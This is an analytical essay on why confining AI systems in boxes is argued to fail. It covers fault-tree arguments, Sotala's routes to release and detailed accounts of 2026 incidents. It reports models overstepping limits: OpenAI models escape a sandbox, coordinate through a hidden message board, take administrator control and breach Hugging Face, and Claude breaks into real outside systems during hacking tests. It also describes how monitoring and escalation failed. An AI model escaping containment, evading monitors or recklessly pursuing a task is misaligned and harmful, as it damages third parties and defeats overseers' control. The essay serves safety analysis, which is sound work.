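# Why AI boxing is argued to fail: careless developers, weak regulation and the pressure to release

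## What boxing an AI means, and the three arguments that it will not last

AI boxing means running an artificial intelligence system so that it can affect the outside world only through a few channels that its keepers control. It is also called confinement or containment. The idea developed around hypothetical machines far more capable than their makers. The reasoning is that if nobody knows how to give such a machine the right aims, its owners can at least limit what it can do. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists boxing as a "capability control method", one that controls a system's surroundings rather than its motives. The gatekeeper is the person who decides what passes between the system and the world, or whether the system goes free.

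Boxes differ in how tight they are. The tightest is a computer in a locked room with no network connection and nobody reading the output. An oracle is a little looser. It only answers questions, so its one channel to the world is the text on a gatekeeper's screen. Developers today mostly use sandboxes, which are looser still. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a model can write files and run programs without, if all goes well, affecting anything outside. Some sandboxes have no network access, while others let the model fetch software from an approved list or reach a handful of websites. The loosest boxes give the model open internet access and rely on logs, filters and somebody with the authority to stop the run. Each loosening makes the system more useful and adds to what the people running it must get right.

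### Breaking out and being let out

Discussions of boxing tend to mix two questions. The first is whether a clever enough system could break out of a well-built box. The second is whether people would build such a box, keep it closed for as long as necessary, and comply with anyone who tried to enforce this.

Most of the older discussion is about an AI breaking out of its box. LessWrong's *AI boxing containment*, a reference page on a forum that hosted much of the early debate, names two challenges: stopping the system from interacting with the world, and stopping it from talking someone into opening the box. The page rates long-term success as unlikely, because a superintelligence could probably persuade its human contact to let it out. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this kind of persuasion in the "AI-box experiment", a role-playing game in which he played the machine and often won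 release. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, the experiment may have helped convince the young AI safety community that constraining a superintelligence was a dead end. Vermeer and Heitzenrater object to this fatalism in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a piece based on their report for the research organisation RAND. They point out that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics.

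The dispute matters in practice, since several AI models got out of their test environments in 2026. But even if Vermeer and Heitzenrater are completely right and somebody designs a box that no AI can escape, it would not contain an AI whose developer never used it, or used it for six months and then released the AI.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew the distinction as a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use for nuclear plants and that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. In their tree, containment of a superintelligence fails if its developers create it without any containment, or if it escapes from the containment they use. Either event is enough. As a formula:

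P(failure) = P(no box) + P(box) × P(escape, given a box)

Barrett and Baum did not assign numbers to the branches because they thought the quantities too uncertain. If, for illustration, one project in five uses no box, the chance of failure for a project picked at random cannot fall below 20%, however good boxes become. Research on better boxes lowers the formula's last term but not its first, the chance that a project uses no box.

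The two branches also call for different remedies. Barrett and Baum link better confinement technology to the branch where the AI escapes, and review boards to the branch where no containment exists. These boards could inspect research projects and require some form of containment. Barrett and Baum say developers might not contain a system because they are unable to, because they believe containment would not work, or because they want the system to gain overwhelming power. The second reason means that pessimists who claim boxes never hold give developers who believe them a reason not to use one.

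One more feature of the tree matters for reading everything that follows. Failed containment is only one of six conditions that must all obtain before Barrett and Baum's model reaches catastrophe. Another is that human attempts to give the system safe aims also fail. Someone who shows that boxing will not last has therefore shown that one safeguard is missing, which is bad news but falls well short of a prediction of disaster. (Their "containment" is also a wider term than boxing, as it takes in AI systems that police other AI systems.)

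### The three arguments in standard form

There are three arguments that boxing will fail because of human failures. None of them depends on the AI being smarter than the people containing it. They are easier to test when their premises are stated.

The argument from careless developers:

1. A box works only while the people who run it set it up properly, watch it, and act on signs of trouble.
2. People keep this up only if they believe that the system might be dangerous, and if they work in an organisation with a good safety culture, meaning habits that lead staff to notice, report and act on danger.
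3. Sooner or later, some developer of a powerful system will lack the belief or the habits.
4. So, sooner or later, a powerful system will run without a working box.

The argument from weak regulation:

1. Some developers will not keep powerful systems boxed unless somebody makes them.
2. Only governments have the authority to make them.
3. Governments will not manage it in time and in every country where someone could build such a system.
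4. So a powerful system will run without a working box.

The argument from pressure to release:

1. Developers build powerful systems for the sake of what those systems can do in the world.
2. A box tight enough to be safe locks most of that value in.
3. People who own something valuable that they cannot use come under growing pressure to let it out, and some of them will give way.
4. So somebody will let a powerful system out on purpose.

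Most of the disagreement about each argument is over one premise. For careless developers, the premise is that someone will eventually slip up. Critics can answer that airlines and nuclear operators have kept up tedious precautions for decades, and defenders can reply that those industries learned to do so from crashes and meltdowns. For pressure to release, the premise is that people can't get the benefits of an AI while it is boxed. If a narrow channel can carry results that people can check for themselves, much of the pressure goes away.

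The argument from weak regulation assumes that governments will fail, which is doubtful. Barrett and Baum list real obstacles: a review board has to judge correctly which research is risky, a national board may have no power over work in other countries, and secret projects may escape review. They also mention that an international treaty could partly solve the problem of work in other countries. More recent evidence is thin. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) used a Delphi study (a survey in which a panel answers over several rounds) to ask 24 American experts in AI technology and policy which legal and policy measures would help, because the effectiveness of such measures "remains uncertain". That uncertainty should not reassure anyone relying on regulation, but it does not show that governments will fail.

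Any one of the three arguments, if sound, would be enough to defeat boxing as a lasting safeguard, because a lasting box has to hold for every developer with a dangerous system, in every year that such systems exist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a well-run project has a 5% chance each year of leaving its system effectively unboxed, and that the chances are independent. Over twenty project-years (four companies for five years, say), the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Cutting the yearly risk to 1% lowers that to 18%, which is much better but still a higher risk of failure than anyone would accept from a dam. How much a single lapse matters depends on the system. One would presumably be enough for disaster with a superintelligence that had bad aims, while people have so far been able to clean up after lapses with the models of 2026.

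However, the three arguments are less independent than they look when listed separately. The argument from weak regulation needs a reason why developers would not box their systems voluntarily, and the most obvious reasons are carelessness and the pressure to release. The argument from pressure to release holds only if no government forbids the release, so an enforceable ban would answer it directly. Carelessness is harder for a government to cure, because an inspector can require a company to have a box but cannot supply the daily attention needed to keep it secure.

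### Sotala's routes to an unconfined AI

Kaj Sotala's blog post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), which draws on an earlier survey by Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, gives the fullest list of ways a box can fail. It answers a common criticism that stories of AI catastrophe require a long chain of unlikely steps. Sotala replies that many of the steps have alternatives, so blocking one route to an unconfined AI achieves little if several others stay open.

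The first argument is that the AI could escape, either by manipulating people or by exploiting a weakness in the security arrangements. Sotala allows that careful designers might succeed in combining a system that has some motivation to stay confined with several outside safeguards that monitor it.

Most of the post is about voluntary release, and its longest discussion covers profit and competition. Sotala argues that businesses have always automated what they could, and that a capable AI in charge of a company could think faster than its managers, take in more information and waste no effort on office politics. On this argument, owners who hold back will lose to rivals who do not. Sotala expects the pressure to appear while systems are still narrow and to grow as they become more general.

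Sotala raises the obvious objection that a malfunction could ruin the company, which should make large, established firms cautious. One answer is that start-ups have less to lose, so caution among the incumbents gives them an opening. Another is that firms already take this risk in finance. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million through a software glitch, yet four years later Sotala could still describe firms trusting trading algorithms with enormous sums. The example is good evidence that the risk of a huge private loss does not keep firms from handing over control, but it is weaker evidence about boxing. Knight's program was a fast, narrow tool that nobody had ever thought of confining, and the loss fell largely on Knight itself. A company deciding whether to release something that might harm everyone is in a different position, but it would not obviously be more cautious,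 because outsiders would bear most of the harm.

Sotala sees the same trend in armed forces, which have been moving the human operator from "in the loop", where a person must approve each lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in. With some missile-defence systems, the operator has only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala concedes that these systems carry out preprogrammed sequences and are more automatic than autonomous.

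The remaining motives for release have less to do with money. Some people may come to think that confining an AI is wrong, or feel towards it as they would towards their own child. Others may release it because they are confident that it is safe, and they might believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have given it human values. A team also keeps a system confined only if it takes the danger seriously. Sotala observed that AI researchers in 2016 used no confinement safeguards, reasonably enough given how limited their systems were. He hoped that safeguards would appear as systems grew more general, and thought that this would depend on the safety culture of the field and of the particular group. The last motive is desperation, which Sotala takes from the economist James Miller. A person who is dying, or a government that is losing a war, might free a dangerous system because a small chance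 of rescue is better than near-certain death.

In the last route, the AI stays in its box and people simply do what it advises. They may lack the time or confidence to check its recommendations, and after a long run of good ones it becomes hard to argue with its advice. People can also avoid blame by following it, much as officials do by sticking to procedure. In a 2018 follow-up, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala gives the example of a corporate adviser that has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. The follow-up also adds release by criminals or terrorists to the list, and distinguishes confidence that the system is too weak to do harm from confidence that its values are good.

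On Sotala's list, release for profit matches the argument from pressure to release, and misplaced confidence is a large part of the argument from careless developers. The idealists, the desperate and the criminals fit neither, but the argument from weak regulation depends on such people, who will not keep a system boxed unless somebody makes them. Regulation might close a route rather than being one itself, though Sotala is unsure about this. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Some conceptual highlights*, Sotala assumes that remedies exist and suggests that some kind of regulation might deal with companies that put early general AI in charge of daily business. Sotala adds that such rules would need to get many details right, and claims no expertise in them.

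A list of this sort also has a built-in weakness, because it shows many routes to failure but gives no probability for any of them. Seven routes with a one-in-a-thousand chance each add up to less than one route with a one-in-ten chance. Sotala's reasoning does establish the 2016 post's conclusion that ways of confining an AI would not be sufficient "even if we knew that those ways worked". Judging how likely people are to take any of these routes requires evidence about actual companies and governments.

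### From "nobody would connect it" to agents that read email

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody should build superintelligence with present methods, think the evidence already shows that developers won't keep an AI in a box. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, one of the book's online supplements, answers its title's question in two parts. The first, "They won't", is a claim about how people will behave. The second is "It wouldn't work if they did", because a box that lets nothing through is useless, while one that lets useful results through also lets the machine's influence through. This second part is about a machine whose work its keepers cannot check, so it belongs mostly with the question of breaking out.

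In support, they recall that some fifteen years earlier, sceptics used to object that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action, and that any sensible builder would keep it in a physical and digital box with trained, suspicious gatekeepers. Researchers at the time did study such arrangements seriously. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviewed the methods for controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even in that narrow case. By 2016, Sotala noted, almost in passing, that many AI systems were directly connected to the internet.

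The large change came with commercial chatbots. ChatGPT could not look anything up when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, but by March 2023 the company was testing add-ons that let it browse the web and run code. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, developers now train their models on internet-connected computers, mostly rented from cloud companies, and let the models run code of their own, within limits that outsiders regularly break. They also write that smaller firms attach each new model to every tool they can find, and that Microsoft and Apple have promoted assistants that see a user's email, photos and calendar. Security lagged behind these connections. A 2024 study they cite found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks for linking language models to other programs. They add that there are now too many interactions for people to monitor effectively.

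Products have since moved further in the same direction. At the end of 2026, the leading models work as agents. They use a computer and the internet to carry out tasks, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Customers would not pay for an agent that had no access to files, code or the web.

This history counts strongly against the sceptics of 2010 or so, who predicted that companies would be cautious about connecting AI to the world, when in fact companies made the connection a selling point. But the sceptics had in mind a machine that its builders would recognise as dangerous, and the companies that connected chatbots to email thought, correctly for the most part, that those chatbots could do little harm. The history illustrates the route Sotala described, in which developers leave a system unconfined because they are confident it is weak. It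 does not show whether the same companies would hold back a model they judged dangerous. Connection is now the default, so a developer who wants a box must notice in time that the newest model needs one, and then take away access that customers and staff are used to having.

### A box that only has to hold for a while

The best general reply to all three arguments accepts that confinement will be temporary and treats the box as a place for testing. Developers keep a new system confined for weeks or months, learn what it can do and how it behaves, and use the results to decide whether to release it, change it or shut it down. Barrett and Baum mention this use of confinement, with the AI wholly disconnected from the world while people test its safety, and credit the idea to Yampolskiy and the researcher Joshua Fox.

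The reply weakens each of the arguments. Staff can stay alert for three months more easily than for twenty years, and on the invented 5% figure above, a single project confined for three months runs a risk of just over 1%. A government that could never enforce permanent confinement may be able to require a test before release. Owners who would not give up a valuable product may well accept a delay.

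The second part of the reply is that partial confinement still helps. In the formula from Barrett and Baum's tree, halving the chance of escape halves the escape term, whatever happens to the other term. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom took a similar position in 2012, when they judged physical controls insufficient on their own but recommended them in every case. The usual objection is that a mediocre box creates false security, because a team may feel it has done its duty by switching on the standard precautions. That risk is real, but it seems a strange reason to prefer no box, and a company can reduce it by being honest with its staff about how much protection the box provides.

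The testing reply depends on several conditions. Developers learn little from a test if the system can recognise it and behaves well because it is being tested. The box has to hold during the test, when the developer knows least about the system inside. Someone has to be willing to act on a bad result, even when colleagues have a launch date to meet and the government may not be checking. And a release that follows a good result is sometimes irreversible. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, nobody can box it again if the test missed something.

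## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident: warnings that did not stop a test

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Even a temporary box has to contain the models during a test like this. OpenAI's staff had been seeing signs of trouble for weeks, but the work continued.

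A blunt version of the argument from careless developers is that AI researchers don't care about security, which would explain the incident. Enough is now public about what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, to check this claim.

### What staff saw, and what they did

According to OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that a model was getting onto the internet without permission and using an improvised message board to communicate with other copies of itself. Nobody told the people who would later have to decide whether testing was safe.

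OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published with the blog post on August 26, gives the fullest account of the next few weeks. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on the research network. They traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test in which models try to break into software, and found that the models were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

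This is the most puzzling decision in the episode, because the responders had correctly identified what was happening. OpenAI has not published their reasoning. One plausible explanation is that they took an alarm about hacking during a hacking test as a sign that the test was working as intended. OpenAI also describes cheating by models as a problem its staff deal with constantly, so the behaviour may have seemed routine.

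A week later, the models' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, and responders found that the models had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the stolen access, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported a flaw to the software's maker. Testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or what the models' messages to each other meant, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. The leaders had treated the incident as a software fault, and they handled that fault quickly and competently.

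The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13, and the company disclosed it on July 16. At the time, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data.

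On July 19 OpenAI received another alert, this time that models were breaking into its own infrastructure, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On July 20 the staff compared evidence with Hugging Face, found that both companies had been tracking the same stolen credentials, and concluded that OpenAI's models were probably the intruders. OpenAI said so publicly on July 21.

OpenAI then moved fast, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It could hardly have kept quiet for long, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. But people who did not care about security would probably not have shut down so much so quickly.

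### The monitoring that was not running

OpenAI already had automated monitors that might have caught the problem. They checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out as they work, for signs of misconduct. The monitors covered many of OpenAI's most advanced training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not the tests in which the incident happened.

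OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That alert would have come by July 10, nine days before the one that started the investigation.

The estimate probably slightly overstates the monitors' effectiveness. It describes the system in late August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, and the version available in early July might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The June 27 alert was accurate and reached the right kind of staff, but the run continued.

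OpenAI left some protections off because ExploitGym is meant to measure the most a model can do, and the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests would have lowered the scores. The instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT might also have distorted the measurement. OpenAI later found that these instructions and software can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold.

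But this does not explain why OpenAI ran the test without monitors. A program that only reads a model's reasoning does not reduce the model's abilities, so OpenAI could have monitored the test without distorting it. The company has since required such monitoring in all tests where its stronger models use tools, so it evidently accepts that monitoring is compatible with accurate testing.

### Three meanings of indifference

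People who call AI researchers indifferent to security can mean that researchers do not believe in the danger, that a company believes in it but will not spend money or time on protection, or that staff see a sign of trouble and do not tell anyone who could act. These problems need different remedies. Evidence might persuade researchers who do not believe in the danger, but a company that will not spend on protection needs a board or a regulator to change its incentives, and staff who do not report signs of trouble need clear rules about whom to tell.

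Disbelief in the danger does not explain the OpenAI case well. The company ran ExploitGym, and ran it in a sandbox, because it thought its models might be dangerous hackers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at both companies were alarmed by their unreleased models. Mills wrote four months after the incident, which may have changed people's minds, so the report is weaker evidence of what staff believed in May.

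The incident does fit a narrower kind of disbelief. The staff on call on June 27 may well have accepted that AI could be dangerous in general, but they evidently did not think this run was dangerous enough to stop. OpenAI similarly admits that the sandbox's controls balanced security against usefulness according to the company's "understanding of the threat at the time". A general belief that AI is dangerous does not keep a model contained unless staff apply it to the specific model and run they are overseeing.

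The main evidence that OpenAI was unwilling to delay tests for better security is a New York Times report of September 29 by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), a blog post by a long-standing critic of the AI companies, quotes the report's opening. Months before the incident, the report says, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures.

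The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised these worries, but the claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke without the company's permission. The executives' reason, a launch date, does not directly explain why the test of the model mainly responsible lacked monitors, because that model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, did become a public product. Still, the employees had complained about poorly monitored tests, and the incident happened during one. If their account is right, the carelessness came at least partly from the pressure to release, so the two were not separate causes.

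OpenAI concedes in its blog post that staff failed to pass on what they saw. It lists weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" among the causes of the incident, and accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report published the same day, OpenAI wrote "could have" instead of "should have", which admits a missed opportunity but not a fault. The July 5 responders decided to restart testing without knowing something their colleagues had known since May.

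The evidence is strongest that warnings were not passed on, because OpenAI admits this. There is also fairly good evidence that the company was unwilling to pay for closer monitoring. The evidence does not show that its staff dismissed the danger, since at least two of them tried to get executives to act on it.

The argument from careless developers requires only that they lapse sooner or later, even if they care about safety. OpenAI had a sandbox, a monitoring system and security staff on call when it lapsed. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, the incident counts as an escape from a box, rather than a failure to use one. Carelessness can therefore raise the chance of escape as well as the chance that a developer uses no box.

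### Unknown flaws and an "outlier scenario"

OpenAI's main defence is that it had tested the sandbox and that the models got out through unknown flaws in another company's software. OpenAI (2026) stressed this in its first public statements, which described the test environment as highly isolated. The defence has some force, because no developer can patch a flaw that neither it nor the software's maker has discovered, so even a careful team's sandbox can fail.

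However, unknown flaws explain only why the sandbox failed, not why testing continued after staff had seen it fail. By July 5 OpenAI knew that its models could find such flaws, because they had just found one. Two days later it restarted the tests with that flaw fixed, and the models found another. OpenAI concluded from the incident that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, a principle security engineers had already worked on for decades.

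OpenAI's technical report describes the episode as an "outlier scenario" that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": the test contained impossible tasks, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other copies drew them away from their instructions. In late July, the company said its review had so far found nothing else of similar severity.

There are good reasons to doubt that the combination was so unexpected. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, so the company had reason to suspect that some were impossible. In May, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that these included escapes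 from sandboxes and attempts to hide what the agents had done. In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, but a one-off could also mean an unlucky run of human decisions. Staff had three chances to stop and think: in late May, on June 27, and between July 5 and July 7. Suppose they would normally stop a test four times out of five when they saw a sign like this, and that the three occasions were independent. The chance of missing all three would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. That could still be bad luck, because a company that runs a great many tests will occasionally see an event this unlikely, and outsiders hear about the test where every check failed, not about those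 where somebody stepped in.

The weaker part of the calculation is its assumption that the misses were independent. The July 5 responders might have decided differently if anyone had told them about May and June, so the misses probably had a common cause. This is encouraging, because a company can fix a common cause, but until it does, the same thing is likely to happen again.

### The 30-minute rule and what it leaves open

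OpenAI's new rules are aimed at that cause. The company is writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. Its monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

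Under the new 30-minute rule, a run stops unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. On June 27, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, so the whole process might take an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the intrusion lasted for days, but a faster attack could be over within that hour.

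Whether the 30-minute rule applies depends on what counts as severe. OpenAI gives the violation of a critical security boundary as an example, but was still developing its severity scale when it published the report. The June 27 alert began as a report of odd network activity. If a similar alert were rated less severe today, the rule would not apply, and whoever was on call would again have to use their own judgement.

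OpenAI also accepted slower research from the first days of its response to the incident, and it later paused some training of its newest models. This counts against the idea that the company will never accept delays for the sake of protection. It does not show that the company would accept them before an incident, when it can see the launch date but not the benefit of waiting.

Critics doubt the changes go far enough. Marcus thinks the board should replace the company's management. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The new rules also do more about staff who fail to pass on a warning than about executives who receive one and decline to act. The two employees in the Times report had already taken their concern to top executives. OpenAI's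 internal safety group assesses whether safeguards are adequate, but it only makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight, and it would presumably have to be the one to overrule an executive who was in a hurry.

### What outside investigators could examine

Within days, OpenAI faced pressure for an outside account of the incident. Fortune (2026) reported that at a press event on July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about it, saying the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, but he soon asked the company for "radical transparency" and to release the details, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

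OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings, and two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to carry out a separate investigation. The three published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, read material from about 1,300 transcripts of the models' work and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data.

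The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, all about the models: which ones took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The review covered June 26 to July 13, so it left out the sighting in late May and the discovery later in July. The June 27 alert fell within that period, but the investigators had no mandate to assess how staff handled it.

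Almost everything known about what people at OpenAI did comes from the company's account or from the two employees who went to the Times. OpenAI's admissions are probably reliable, since a company has little reason to invent embarrassing facts. Its favourable claims, such as how early the new monitoring would have raised the alarm, have had no comparable public check. Forlini (2026) also notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the models.

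Even on the questions within scope, the investigators worked under restrictions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 quotations from the models' reasoning in a private version, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either, because the company had cut off access to it.

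The investigators also had too much material to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse it. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that the investigators warned this could weaken their findings. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They never caught it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

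METR, which investigated the incident, depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues write that these incentives affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

METR had said in July that a fuller inquiry would need investigators to run the models involved, search the training data, interview staff and judge whether the developer's remedies dealt with the causes. OpenAI's agreement allowed the interviews but excluded any judgement of the remedies. Finding out who decided to keep testing, and why, may require people with legal powers to demand documents, such as the state attorneys general who have begun to take an interest.

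## Tests at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that ran with internet access

OpenAI's staff had alarms but misjudged them. Two other sets of hacking tests came to light within weeks, one at Anthropic and one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The models in these tests did not have to break out, because they had internet access from the start. Anthropic had left the connection open by mistake, and AISI had done so deliberately. Both organisations take the dangers of AI more seriously than most, so the argument from careless developers may apply even to people who care about the risks.

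### A test that everyone believed was offline

Anthropic relies partly on outside firms to build and help run its hacking tests. One of them, Irregular, built exercises in which Claude, Anthropic's model, had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular but does not explain what each had assumed. In a few runs, Claude got into the real systems of outside organisations while trying to finish its exercise. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* because the models had not "escaped".

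The earliest break-in happened in January 2026, but nobody noticed any of them until July, and Anthropic found the January one only in August. Anthropic and Irregular had not properly checked every route to the internet before testing began, and nobody was watching these runs live. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. A reviewer who opened a transcript from one of these runs would have read that Claude was offline, and could easily have mistaken a real target for part of the test. Of the three affected organisations that Anthropic identified in July, it could at first reach only two, and neither had detected anything.

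Anthropic found the problem because OpenAI had disclosed its own. On July 23, two days after OpenAI named its models as the Hugging Face intruders, Anthropic began reviewing its old tests and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the oldest from April. Anthropic acted quickly and without being forced to, but the evidence had been in its files for months, and anyone who looked would probably have found it in a day or two.

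Anthropic was working to strengthen its security during those months. In early April it had started a company-wide effort that took priority over research where necessary and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic concedes that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A test range had looked low-risk because the companies in it were fictional.

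### What one run in 23,500 means

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them ended in a break-in:

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,500

A small risk per run adds up when a company does many runs. A developer that does another 141,006 runs under the same conditions should expect about six more break-ins. If the runs were independent, the chance of no break-ins would be about 50% over roughly 16,300 runs and about 0.25% over all 141,006.

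But four of the six runs belonged to the same exercise and hit the same organisation, so the six are closer to three independent accidents. The next batch of tests could easily produce no accidents or twenty.

The denominator is a bigger problem. Anthropic counted all runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, a much broader category than runs in which the connection was open, the intended target was out of reach and a real one was available. The figure doesn't show how often incidents happen under those narrower conditions, so it can't be used to predict what Claude would do the next time somebody leaves a connection open.

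The numerator of the one-in-23,500 rate was also too low. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, the one from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as bad. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. That rate is nearly three thousand times lower than one in 23,500, almost entirely because the wider search added transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking.

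### From an operational failure to misaligned conduct

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). It reasoned that Claude had been misinformed about its surroundings and had treated real systems as part of the game. Some commentators still take roughly this view of the year's breakouts. In the TechRadar opinion piece *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, O'Brien (2026) blames flawed evaluations rather than rogue models.

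By September Anthropic had revised its explanation to also attribute the incidents to two kinds of misaligned conduct: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic admits that it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed. Its researchers had since re-run the worst case, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5, from various points, each time editing the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

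The newer diagnosis deserves more weight. It rests on experiments, whereas Anthropic had put the first together in about a week, and a company that sells Claude would presumably rather have found a badly configured machine than a badly behaved model. It also changes how much an ordinary mistake costs. Roughly:

P(harm) = P(the box is open) × P(the model does harm, given an open box)

In July, Anthropic could treat the model's harmful behaviour as mostly a by-product of the flawed test environment, which it could address by telling Claude the truth about where it was. When the company recreated the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these results carry over to the real world. If the real rates are anywhere near these, a developer can't rely on the model's good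 behaviour to make up for a flaw in the containment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### The UK institute's deliberate choice

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was running a hacking exercise with seven models on simulated networks. All 122 runs had open internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, explains that the institute wanted to measure the most a model could do, that a capable human attacker would have internet access, and that the models needed to download tools. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time but no longer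 is.

These are decent reasons. A model tested without ordinary tools may look less dangerous than it is, and a government that trusts the result may then accept safeguards that are too weak. The choice to allow internet access involved a small version of the dilemma behind the argument from pressure to release, in which a tight box blocks most of what makes a system worth running. In these tests, a tight box would have limited what the testers could learn about the danger.

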